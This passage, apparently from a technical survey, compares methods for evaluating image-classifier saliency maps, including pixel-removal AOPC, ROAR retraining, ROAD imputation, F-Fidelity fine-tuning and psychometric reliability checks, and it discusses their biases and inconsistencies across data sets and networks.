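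On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature counted for or against the class. Keeping the sign helps a ranking only to the extent that the sign is right, so LRP's separation of positive and negative evidence may help less on a large photograph classifier than it appears to in the digit examples. The test does not contradict the AOPC ranking, however, because it left out sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule, and it used random sets of features rather than the top of each map's ranking.

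The AOPC comparison shows only that LRP finds the regions that matter to these two networks sooner than deconvolution or sensitivity analysis does when regions are replaced with uniform noise, starting with the most relevant. This held on three image sets and at five region sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But both networks have the same architecture, and the comparison did not include a second replacement value or the reverse order of removal. Binder and colleagues did test the reverse order on CIFAR-10, but only for LRP. The output fell most slowly when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first.

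## The case for retraining the network after removal

In the AOPC comparison, the network's output could fall because the removed region mattered or because the patches of noise that replaced it were unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that nobody can tell these two causes apart without retraining the network. A network treats a grey pixel as missing information only if it has learned to do so in training.

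The remedy is to train a new network on the images with pixels removed. If the new network classifies them well, the images still contain the information needed to classify them, even if the original network did badly.

Retraining can greatly change the accuracy measured after pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet, and it classified 76.68 per cent of the intact test images correctly. They then replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the mean colour. The original network's accuracy dropped to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Retraining recovered about five-sixths of the loss, so most of the drop came from the altered images being unlike those the original network was trained on. This is an extreme case, since the AOPC comparison overwrote much less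 of each image.

### Remove and retrain, step by step

The procedure is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network on the intact images, and compute a map for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
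4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A lower final accuracy indicates a better map. The score describes a method's performance over a whole data set, unlike a removal curve for a single photograph.

Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, and two smaller collections, Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds) and Food-101 (75,750 photographs of dishes). They tested 18 kinds of map and also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. This produced 540 altered data sets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. As controls, they used a random ordering of pixels and a Sobel filter, which marks edges with a fixed formula. Neither depends on the network, so any useful map should beat both.

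### The check on artificial data

Before the large experiment, the researchers tested ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the informative features. Each example had 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here $z$ is the signal that decides the label $y$, $\eta$ is noise shared by all the features, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each one. The fixed vector $a$ is nonzero only in its first four entries, so only four features carry the signal. The researchers fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the correct order, in random order and in reverse order.

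The fixed model's accuracy fell quickly under the reverse order, which removes the 12 uninformative features first, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone, at 75 per cent removal. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR showed this ranking to be the worst possible.

In the formula, the shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, and a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it. The fitted model therefore gives them nonzero weights, and removing them brings the noise back. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The original model thus relied on the 12 features even though they carry no information about the label by themselves. The check supports ROAR if an important feature is one that carries information about the label, but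 counts against it if faithfulness means reporting what the trained model used.

### Which maps beat random ordering

The three basic maps in the experiment were the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation applies both the gradient rule and the deconvolution rule at each ReLU, so a signal passes back only if it is positive and the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass.

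The researchers also applied three methods to each basic map. All three add random noise to the image 15 times and compute a map for each noisy copy. SmoothGrad averages these maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

After removal of the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels, the retrained networks had these accuracies, in per cent:

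| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random ordering | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of integrated gradients | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |
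| SmoothGrad-Squared of guided backpropagation | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |
| VarGrad of integrated gradients | 25.25 | 16.43 | 25.15 |
| VarGrad of guided backpropagation | 14.93 | 5.20 | 23.88 |

All three basic maps did worse than random ordering and the edge filter. Hooker and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they say it held at every fraction of pixels removed. In their results, guided backpropagation beat random ordering by 0.4 to 1.6 points on all three data sets when 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. The gradient and integrated gradients did worse than random ordering throughout.

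Plain SmoothGrad did not improve the gradient or integrated gradients. On Food-101, when SmoothGrad was applied to the gradient and the top 90 per cent of pixels in the resulting ranking were removed, the retrained network still reached 83.14 per cent accuracy, barely below the accuracy with intact images. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random ordering by a wide margin with every basic map.

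The sign of the scores may explain part of the failure. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, whereas sensitivity analysis in the 2015 comparison used its magnitude. Removing the top 90 per cent of pixels in a signed ranking leaves those with strongly negative derivatives, which may be as informative as the pixels at the top.

The reverse version of the experiment fits this explanation. On ImageNet, networks trained on the top tenth of the integrated-gradients ranking reached 70.38 per cent accuracy and networks trained on the bottom tenth reached 68.20, while a random tenth gave about 63.6. Squaring the scores, so that only their size counted, made the basic maps slightly better than random ordering. The finding that gradients are worse than random therefore applies mainly to signed rankings.

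Squaring alone gave only small gains, so it does not explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered across the picture.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about the winner of the 2015 comparison, because it included neither LRP nor plain deconvolution and tested sensitivity analysis only as the squared gradient. Hooker and colleagues warn against treating integrated gradients and guided backpropagation as representative of other methods.

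### A retrained network is a different network

The maps explain the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the procedure. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very probably contained information that the original network used. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or the same information remains elsewhere in the image.

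Redundancy is a serious problem for ROAR because photographs contain so much of it that accuracy is still 63.53 per cent on a random tenth of the pixels. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map gives the first pixel a high score and the second zero. Removing the first pixel ruins the original network's output, but a retrained network uses the second instead, and its accuracy does not change. ROAR therefore gives the faithful map no credit for identifying the first pixel.

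Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall sharply once every copy of the information has gone, and they use several removal fractions to detect that drop. This helps in comparing maps that rank all the copies highly, but it does not help a map that correctly gives a low score to a copy the network never used. They acknowledge this problem for models that select only some of their features, and suggest recomputing the importance scores after each retraining. They consider deep networks exempt because all the features can contribute to the output, but a network does not necessarily use every pixel it could.

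Unlike pixel removal with a fixed network, ROAR thus measures how much information about the class a method's top-ranked pixels contain that the remaining pixels do not. This is useful for studying a data set, and it overlaps with faithfulness when the network uses most of the available evidence. The overlap is less reliable when the network relies on a narrow shortcut, and exposing such shortcuts is one of the main reasons for making saliency maps.

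### How the shape of the removed area reveals the class

Retraining also allows a network to learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR paints it over in the mean colour. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the painted area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

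They describe the problem in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. This amount sets upper and lower limits on the accuracy of the best possible classifier. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit of information about the class puts that accuracy between 75 and about 89 per cent.

Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels the procedure removed) and $x'$ the altered image. A vertical bar means "given that one already knows". Then

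$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines the accuracy that ROAR can measure. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term offsets the second and is the part of the mask's information that the altered image does not reveal.

In the left-or-right task, the mask alone determines the class, so the second term is one bit. The pixel values add no further information, so the first term is zero. If the painted area is visible, the third term is also zero and the total is one bit, which allows perfect accuracy even after everything relevant has been removed. If a convincing background fills the hole so that the mask can't be detected, the third term rises to one bit and the total falls to the correct value of zero.

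Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values, using eight kinds of map based on integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The best masks gave an accuracy of almost 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for complete images. A second small network could tell almost without error which pixels the researchers had replaced with the mean colour, so this replacement did little to hide the mask.

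The leak can also raise a map's score. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a map scores higher if accuracy stays high. A meaningless map that ranked the top of the image as least relevant for one class and the bottom for the other would get a perfect score.

### Filling the holes so that the mask is hard to see

Rong and colleagues propose replacing the missing pixels with values that blend in. Their method, noisy linear imputation, treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

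$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, their equations become linked, and a computer solves them together. The procedure then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. Filling pixels from their neighbours works because neighbouring pixels closely resemble each other, with correlations on CIFAR-10 of 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones.

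The researchers ranked the eight maps under different versions of the test. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
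| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With noisy linear imputation, retraining changed the ranking so little that Rong and colleagues dropped it. They call the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". On the same graphics card, evaluating integrated gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR, which retrains the network.

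The new filling also changed the ranking of the maps. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and the network was retrained, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients came last of the four maps in its family with mean-colour filling, but first with noisy linear imputation, where VarGrad came last. This casts doubt on both SmoothGrad's poor ROAR results and VarGrad's good ones, though Rong and colleagues used much smaller images than the original experiment.

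Agreement between versions of a test does not prove that the test is right, because they may all share an error. ROAD's filling also did not make the altered images normal for the network. For one of the SmoothGrad maps, with half the pixels removed, accuracy was 67.52 per cent with retraining and 45.63 per cent without. When the mean colour was used instead, the gap was far larger, with accuracy at 74.95 per cent with retraining and 14.67 per cent without. Unfamiliar images therefore still lower accuracy substantially under ROAD, but they affect the maps similarly enough that the ranking mostly stays the same.

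On Food-101, which has larger photographs, rankings with and without retraining again agreed closely. But without retraining, rankings from the two orders of removal agreed slightly less with the new filling than with a fixed colour. Since ROAD does not retrain, its gain in consistency on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other data.

### Better scores from less information

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise a problem that remains even if the mask's shape reveals nothing about the class. They consider blurring a finished map before using it to remove pixels. The blur uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network decides.

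This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory: processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Let $A$ be the map, $\tilde{A}$ the processed map, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the combination of the network and the explanation method. Then

$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

The inequality places no limit on the ROAR score. Song and colleagues prove that the score can improve while the information disappears, using an image of two pixels, each black or white at random, in which the label is the value of pixel 1. The map's top choice, $Z$, is pixel 1 or pixel 2 with equal probability. The test removes that pixel, so half the time it removes pixel 2 and the label is still visible. They then replace each of the map's two pixel scores with their sum and subtract a tiny amount from pixel 2's. Pixel 1 now always ranks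 first, so the test always removes it and the label is never visible. The ROAR score is now the best possible, although the new map reveals nothing about $Z$.

The proof is valid, but the example is a little convenient, since the processing step happens to favour the pixel that matters. More importantly, a map with less information about the network is not always worse. Removing noise from a recording adds no information either, but it can bring the recording closer to the original sound. If a gradient map is a noisy estimate of the important regions, blurring it could improve its ranking of the pixels, and a better ROAR score would then be correct.

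Stronger evidence of a flaw in ROAR comes from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, using no information about the network in either case. With half of each image removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 70.99 per cent for scattered pixels and 28.15 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, it was 61.95 per cent and 5.33 per cent. Scattered removal leaves pixels from every part of the bird, while a large rectangle can cover it completely. A map can therefore beat random ordering in ROAR merely because its high scores lie close together.

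The researchers then filtered nine kinds of map with either a slight Gaussian blur or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the largest in its neighbourhood. They tested each filter on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels removed, which gives 81 comparisons per filter. The blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 comparisons and max-pooling improved it in 74. Under ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76. Some of the improvements were small, and improvements were largest on CUB-200.

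ROAD is vulnerable because noisy linear imputation can restore an isolated pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours but can only fill a large hole with a smooth blur. Compact masks therefore remove more information than scattered ones in ROAD as well.

Song and colleagues also measured the smoothness of the unprocessed masks by their total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels mostly share the same value. Methods with smoother masks tended to have lower retrained accuracy, and a linear fit accounted for between 82 and 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the data set and the fraction removed. Methods differ in more than smoothness, so this correlation alone does not show that smoothness causes the lower accuracy. But together with the results for random rectangles, it could partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well, since they remove whole objects.

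The ImageNet results from Hooker's group show a sign of the same effect. SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient was among the best methods when the top-ranked pixels were removed. But networks trained on only its top tenth of pixels reached 63.25 per cent accuracy, no better than with a random tenth. If its ranking were simply better, its top tenth should have been more useful. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks next to the scores, but do not advise abandoning ROAR or ROAD.

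### Estimating the damage without retraining

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, keep the original network and try to put an upper limit on the loss of accuracy caused by artefacts in the altered images. They plot accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed, once with the most relevant pixels removed first and once with the least relevant first. $F$ is the area above the first curve and $U$ is the area above the second. They assume $F$ is the sum of a loss from missing information, $F_I$, and a loss from artefacts, $F_A$, and likewise for $U$.

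To estimate the artefacts, they take the mask of a randomly chosen other image, shift it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction and apply it to the image under test. The borrowed mask has the texture of a real one but should not know where the important pixels are. With borrowed masks, the two orders should then remove about the same amount of information, so any difference between the areas, $F^s - U^s$, should come from artefacts. This gives a limit on the artefacts and a range for the quantity of interest:

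$$F_A \le \delta = U + F^s - U^s, \qquad F - \delta \le F_I \le F$$

Because SmoothGrad-Squared had the smallest $U$, Brocki and Chung used its least-relevant-first curves for every method. They also counted negative differences as zero.

They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image, choosing a blur just strong enough to bring accuracy to zero when it covered everything. With up to 20 per cent of the pixels replaced, the results were as follows, with all areas multiplied by 100:

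| Map | $F$ | $\delta$ | Range for $F_I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Random ordering | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

None of the ranges overlap, so any artefacts are too small to change the ranking. With up to 40 per cent of pixels replaced, SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared could no longer be separated, but every map still beat random ordering.

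This contradicts ROAR, in which the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than random ordering on the same data set and type of network. Retraining is only one possible reason. Brocki and Chung also used the absolute values of the scores and replaced pixels with a blur instead of a fixed colour, so their experiment does not show which of the three changes caused the disagreement.

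The limit assumes that the two borrowed masks remove equal amounts of information. The random rectangles give reason to doubt this, because a compact mask can remove far more information than a scattered one of the same size, even when neither depends on the image. If the most relevant pixels form the more compact mask, $\delta$ is too large and the range is merely cautious. If they form the more scattered one, $\delta$ may be too small. A shifted mask also does not follow the outline of the object, so it cannot reproduce artefacts that depend on that outline, such as a false silhouette.

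### Fine-tuning once on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) compromises between keeping the network fixed and fully retraining it. It fine-tunes the original network, continuing its training for a while on images with randomly chosen pixels missing. The network adapts to missing pixels but cannot learn to infer the class from the mask, because random masks contain no information about the class. The same fine-tuned network works for all the maps, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each map and each fraction of pixels removed.

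The test then keeps the damage within the limits of what the network has practised. Instead of removing all of the $s$ top-ranked pixels, it removes a random share $\alpha$ of them:

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels in the image, $\beta$ is the largest fraction removed during fine-tuning, $s$ is the number of top-ranked pixels, and $\alpha_0$ is the share of those that the experimenter would like to remove. Suppose $d$ is 10,000, $\beta$ is 0.1, $s$ is 4,000 and $\alpha_0$ is one half. The test would remove 2,000 pixels, but the limit of $\beta d$ reduces this to 1,000, a quarter of the top-ranked pixels. The score is the average fall in accuracy caused by such removals.

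To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues started with a map that they took to be good and mixed increasing proportions of random noise into it. This gave six versions whose correct order they assumed to know: the noisier, the worse. They compared four metrics on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet. One of the starting maps came from Grad-CAM, which computes scores in a late layer and therefore produces large, smooth blobs. The table gives the rank correlations for removal of the most relevant pixels, where −1 means the correct order and +1 the exact reverse:

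| Data and starting map | Fixed network, full removal | ROAR | Fixed network, random share removed | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the six versions in almost exactly the wrong order, while F-Fidelity did much better but still made mistakes. In the other three rows, removing only a random share of the pixels gave the correct order without fine-tuning, so much of the improvement seems to come from doing less damage. When the test kept the most relevant pixels and removed the others, all four metrics gave the correct order in every row.

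Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's errors to leakage through the mask and possible problems in training. Leakage would fit the Grad-CAM result, because a smooth blob has a recognisable shape that noise breaks up. But the fixed network, which could not learn from the masks, also got the order wrong on CIFAR-100. The result also contradicts the bias Song and colleagues found, since the scattered, noisy masks scored better here than the smooth ones. The effect of a mask's shape evidently depends on the data and the map, so always marking down smooth maps would not correct for it.

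The noise test only shows whether a metric can detect the gradual degradation of a single map. That is easier than deciding between LRP and integrated gradients, whose maps differ systematically. Fine-tuning also changes the network, though less than training a new one does. A network fine-tuned on images with missing pixels may learn to rely on more of the image, but the maps being tested still explain the original network.

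## The case that removal scores are unreliable measurements

Retraining, better filling and fine-tuning are all attempts to make removal scores measure the right thing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined whether the scores are consistent, which is a more basic requirement. They took their methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, where researchers also try to measure things they cannot observe directly.

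Psychometricians call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. A scale that always shows five kilos too much is reliable but not valid. If its readings jump about, it can't be valid either, because validity requires reliability. To check the validity of AOPC, one would need a correct map to compare with. Tomsett and colleagues tried to produce such maps with artificial images, but this worked only for very simple networks, and they could learn little about more complex ones from the results, so they tested reliability instead.

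### Three checks from psychological testing

In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each saliency method is a test, and each image is a rater who administers all the tests. The metric supplies the scores. This gives three checks:

- **Inter-rater reliability:** does the metric rank the methods in the same order on different images?
- **Inter-method reliability:** do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from one image to the next?
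- **Internal consistency:** do different metrics of faithfulness agree about the maps of a single method?

Psychometricians also repeat a test to see whether the result stays the same. Tomsett and colleagues left this check out because their network and saliency methods always give the same result for the same image. The check would still have been useful for scores that use random replacement colours, which can differ between runs.

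### Krippendorff's alpha

The inter-rater check uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. A negative value means the images disagree systematically.

For example, suppose maps A, B and C rank first, second and third on one image, and A and B swap places on another. The squared differences in rank are 1, 1 and 0, so $D_o$ is their mean, 2/3. $D_e$ is the mean squared difference over all 15 possible pairs of the six pooled ranks (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3), which is 1.6. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/3)/1.6, or about 0.58.

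With thousands of images and no ties, alpha calculated this way nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from pairs of images. An alpha of 0.4 therefore means that the ranking on one image only moderately predicts the ranking on another. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often treat values below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It had three blocks of two convolution layers each and no bias terms, and it classified 86 per cent of the test images correctly. They computed four kinds of map:

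- sensitivity analysis
- gradient×input, which is equivalent to epsilon-LRP on this network
- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores
- DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images

As a control they added a Sobel edge detector, which ignores the network.

They measured AOPC on all 10,000 test images, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time, in both orders. They replaced the pixels with either the mean colour of the data set or random colours. As another metric, they correlated each pixel's score with the fall in output when only that pixel was removed. They used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image for this correlation to save computing time.

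When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient×input ranked first if the mean colour replaced them, but DeepSHAP ranked first if random colours did. Sensitivity analysis tied with deep Taylor decomposition with the mean colour but scored better with random colours. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around the average scores were very narrow, so these changes in ranking are not due to chance in the selection of images.

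When the least relevant pixels were removed first, both replacements gave the same ranking, which was roughly the reverse of the ranking from removing the most relevant pixels first. Edge detection, whose map contains no information about the network, came out best along with deep Taylor decomposition. DeepSHAP was third and gradient×input was last.

The rankings also varied greatly from image to image, as the alpha values show:

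| Metric | Mean colour, edge detector included | Random colours, edge detector included | Mean colour, edge detector excluded | Random colours, edge detector excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
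| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high partly because the edge detector tends to rank in about the same place on every image. Among the four real methods, the maximum is 0.37. Alpha rises with the number of pixels removed, so stopping early makes the ranking less consistent.

### What the correlations between metrics show

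Tomsett and colleagues then correlated pairs of metrics across the images, separately for each kind of map. The single-pixel metric correlated weakly with AOPC under MoRF, from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for sensitivity analysis. The two versions of AOPC under MoRF, one using the mean colour and the other random colours, correlated more strongly with each other, from 0.57 to 0.77.

A low AOPC is good under LeRF and bad under MoRF, so a negative correlation with LeRF indicates agreement. The single-pixel metric agreed weakly with LeRF, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.22. MoRF and LeRF disagreed, with positive correlations ranging from 0.11 for edge detection to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. The images on which DeepSHAP did well in one removal order tended to be those on which it did badly in the other. A plausible reason is that, for some images, the network's output falls quickly whichever pixels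 one removes.

Fragile images also complicate the inter-method check. If every map scores well on fragile images and badly on robust ones, the scores of different methods will be highly correlated even if the metric cannot tell good maps from bad ones. A high correlation, which Tomsett and colleagues count as a good sign, may therefore reflect only differences between images. For AOPC under MoRF, the average correlations were 0.47 to 0.67, depending on the settings, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel metric.

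### Noise, or real differences between images

Tomsett and colleagues trace part of the inconsistency to edges. Painting the pixels along an edge in the mean colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so MoRF underrates maps that mark edges. Random colours destroy the edge more thoroughly, and deep Taylor decomposition and edge detection scored better with them. They attribute the reversal between MoRF and LeRF partly to this edge effect and partly to negative scores. Scores also varied with the class of the image. Maps for images of frogs, for example, generally scored better than those for other classes under MoRF and worse under LeRF.

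They used only one network and one task, and they say their results show that such metrics *can* be unreliable, not that they always are.

The analogy with raters is also imperfect, because two psychologists who test the same person should reach the same conclusion, while the most faithful saliency method may differ between images. Gradient×input may be more faithful for a particular picture of a frog, and DeepSHAP for a particular picture of a ship. Even a perfect metric would then have a low alpha, so alpha cannot distinguish measurement error from real differences between images.

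Measuring the same image repeatedly can show how much of the variation in scores is noise. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* for the sensitivity-n test, which removes random sets of pixels. They calculated each score 100 times on 256 images and compared the variation within an image with the total variation. On large photographs, much more of the variation was noise when they removed random sets of single pixels than random sets of whole segments. A 224×224-pixel photograph has so many possible subsets of pixels that 100 random ones are a poor sample, while about 100 segments leave far fewer combinations. The segment version also had a higher alpha on the large photographs. At least some of the inconsistency is therefore measurement error that a better design can reduce.

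### A precise average and an unpredictable image

The average ranking can be precise even when alpha is low. Suppose map A scores better than map B on 60 per cent of 10,000 images. The standard error of that percentage is about half a point, so A almost certainly scores better more often on images of this kind. But someone who relies on A for a single image still has a 40 per cent chance of using the worse map.

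A standard formula from psychometrics, the Spearman–Brown formula, makes the same point for whole rankings. If the rankings from two single images have an average correlation of $\alpha$, then the average rankings from two separate sets of $n$ images have a correlation of about

$$\frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}$$

Tomsett and colleagues found an alpha of 0.13 for MoRF with random colours, which gives a reliability of 0.94 for sets of 100 images and more than 0.999 for sets of 10,000. Even a very inconsistent metric produces a stable average if one tests enough images.

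The alpha values therefore count against using removal scores to decide which explanation to trust for one patient's scan or one rejected photograph, but not against a comparison like the one by Samek and colleagues, who averaged over thousands of images. The more serious evidence against average rankings is that the winner changed with the replacement value and that the ranking reversed when the removal order was reversed. Both problems are systematic, so averaging over more images cannot correct them.

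### Other data sets

The formula also assumes that the new images come from the same source and that the network stays the same. Gevaert and colleagues tested what happens when both change. They compared 14 saliency methods, including the gradient and deconvolution but not LRP, on eight data sets: two of small grey images (MNIST and FashionMNIST), three of small colour images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and three of large photographs (ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365). Their metrics included deletion, insertion, a count of the pixels one must remove before the prediction changes, and a metric that removes whole segments.

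On the small grey images, most methods beat a random map on nearly every metric. On the CIFAR sets and the large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some metrics, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a variant of integrated gradients did well on others. KernelSHAP hides random combinations of image segments and fits a linear model to the network's responses, so its maps are coarse, as are Grad-CAM's. The other three methods make fine-grained maps. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the split, so a method's score may partly depend on how well the level of detail in its map suits the way the metric removes pixels.

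The ranking of the same two methods could also reverse between data sets. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT that needs much more computation, did better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of the images for most metrics. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on a majority of the images for almost all metrics.

A finding by Gevaert and colleagues seems to contradict Tomsett and colleagues. On ImageNet, scores from the same metric with different replacement values (a constant, a blur or random values) had correlations from 0.54 to 0.92, and Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the versions are largely redundant. But these correlations describe how a given method's scores vary across images, and they can be high even when the ranking of methods changes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, scores from the two replacements correlated at 0.71 for gradient×input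 and 0.77 for DeepSHAP, yet which of these methods ranked first depended on the replacement.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) describes a further difficulty with satellite images, where a class such as farmland can fill most of the image and each part of the class area contains similar evidence. In one example, the network's output for "agricultural land" was 0.98 with the top-ranked 10 per cent of pixels removed and still 0.64 with half removed. In another, a black rectangle over part of the farmland raised the output from 0.90 to 0.99. Removing the most relevant pixels first therefore gives good scores to maps of small classes and poor scores to maps of large ones, however faithful the maps are. Klotz and colleagues tested ten metrics on three satellite data sets. The more stable ones measured how a map changes when one adds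 slight noise to the image, randomises the network's weights or chooses a different class to explain. Metrics that compare a map with the outline of the class, or that reward concentrated maps, remove no pixels but were also unreliable for classes that cover a large area.

### Other networks

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods, including sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and LRP. They used 13 pairings of a network with a data set, drawn from six networks and four data sets, and tested each pairing in both removal orders, which gave 26 rankings. They scored each method by the area under the curve of accuracy as pixels were removed.

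They called two rankings strongly consistent if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8:

| What changed between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strongly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The data set | 18 | 5 |
| The removal order | 9 | 0 |

When the most relevant pixels were removed first on ImageNet, LRP ranked last on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided backpropagation did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet but ranked third from last with the same architecture on Food-101.

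The threshold of 0.8 is fairly strict. With eight methods, if two rankings differ only in that the first and fourth methods are swapped, their correlation is 0.79 and they fail the test. The table therefore does not show that the rankings were unrelated, and some of the other comparisons showed moderate agreement. But a swap like this matters to someone who wants to pick the best method.

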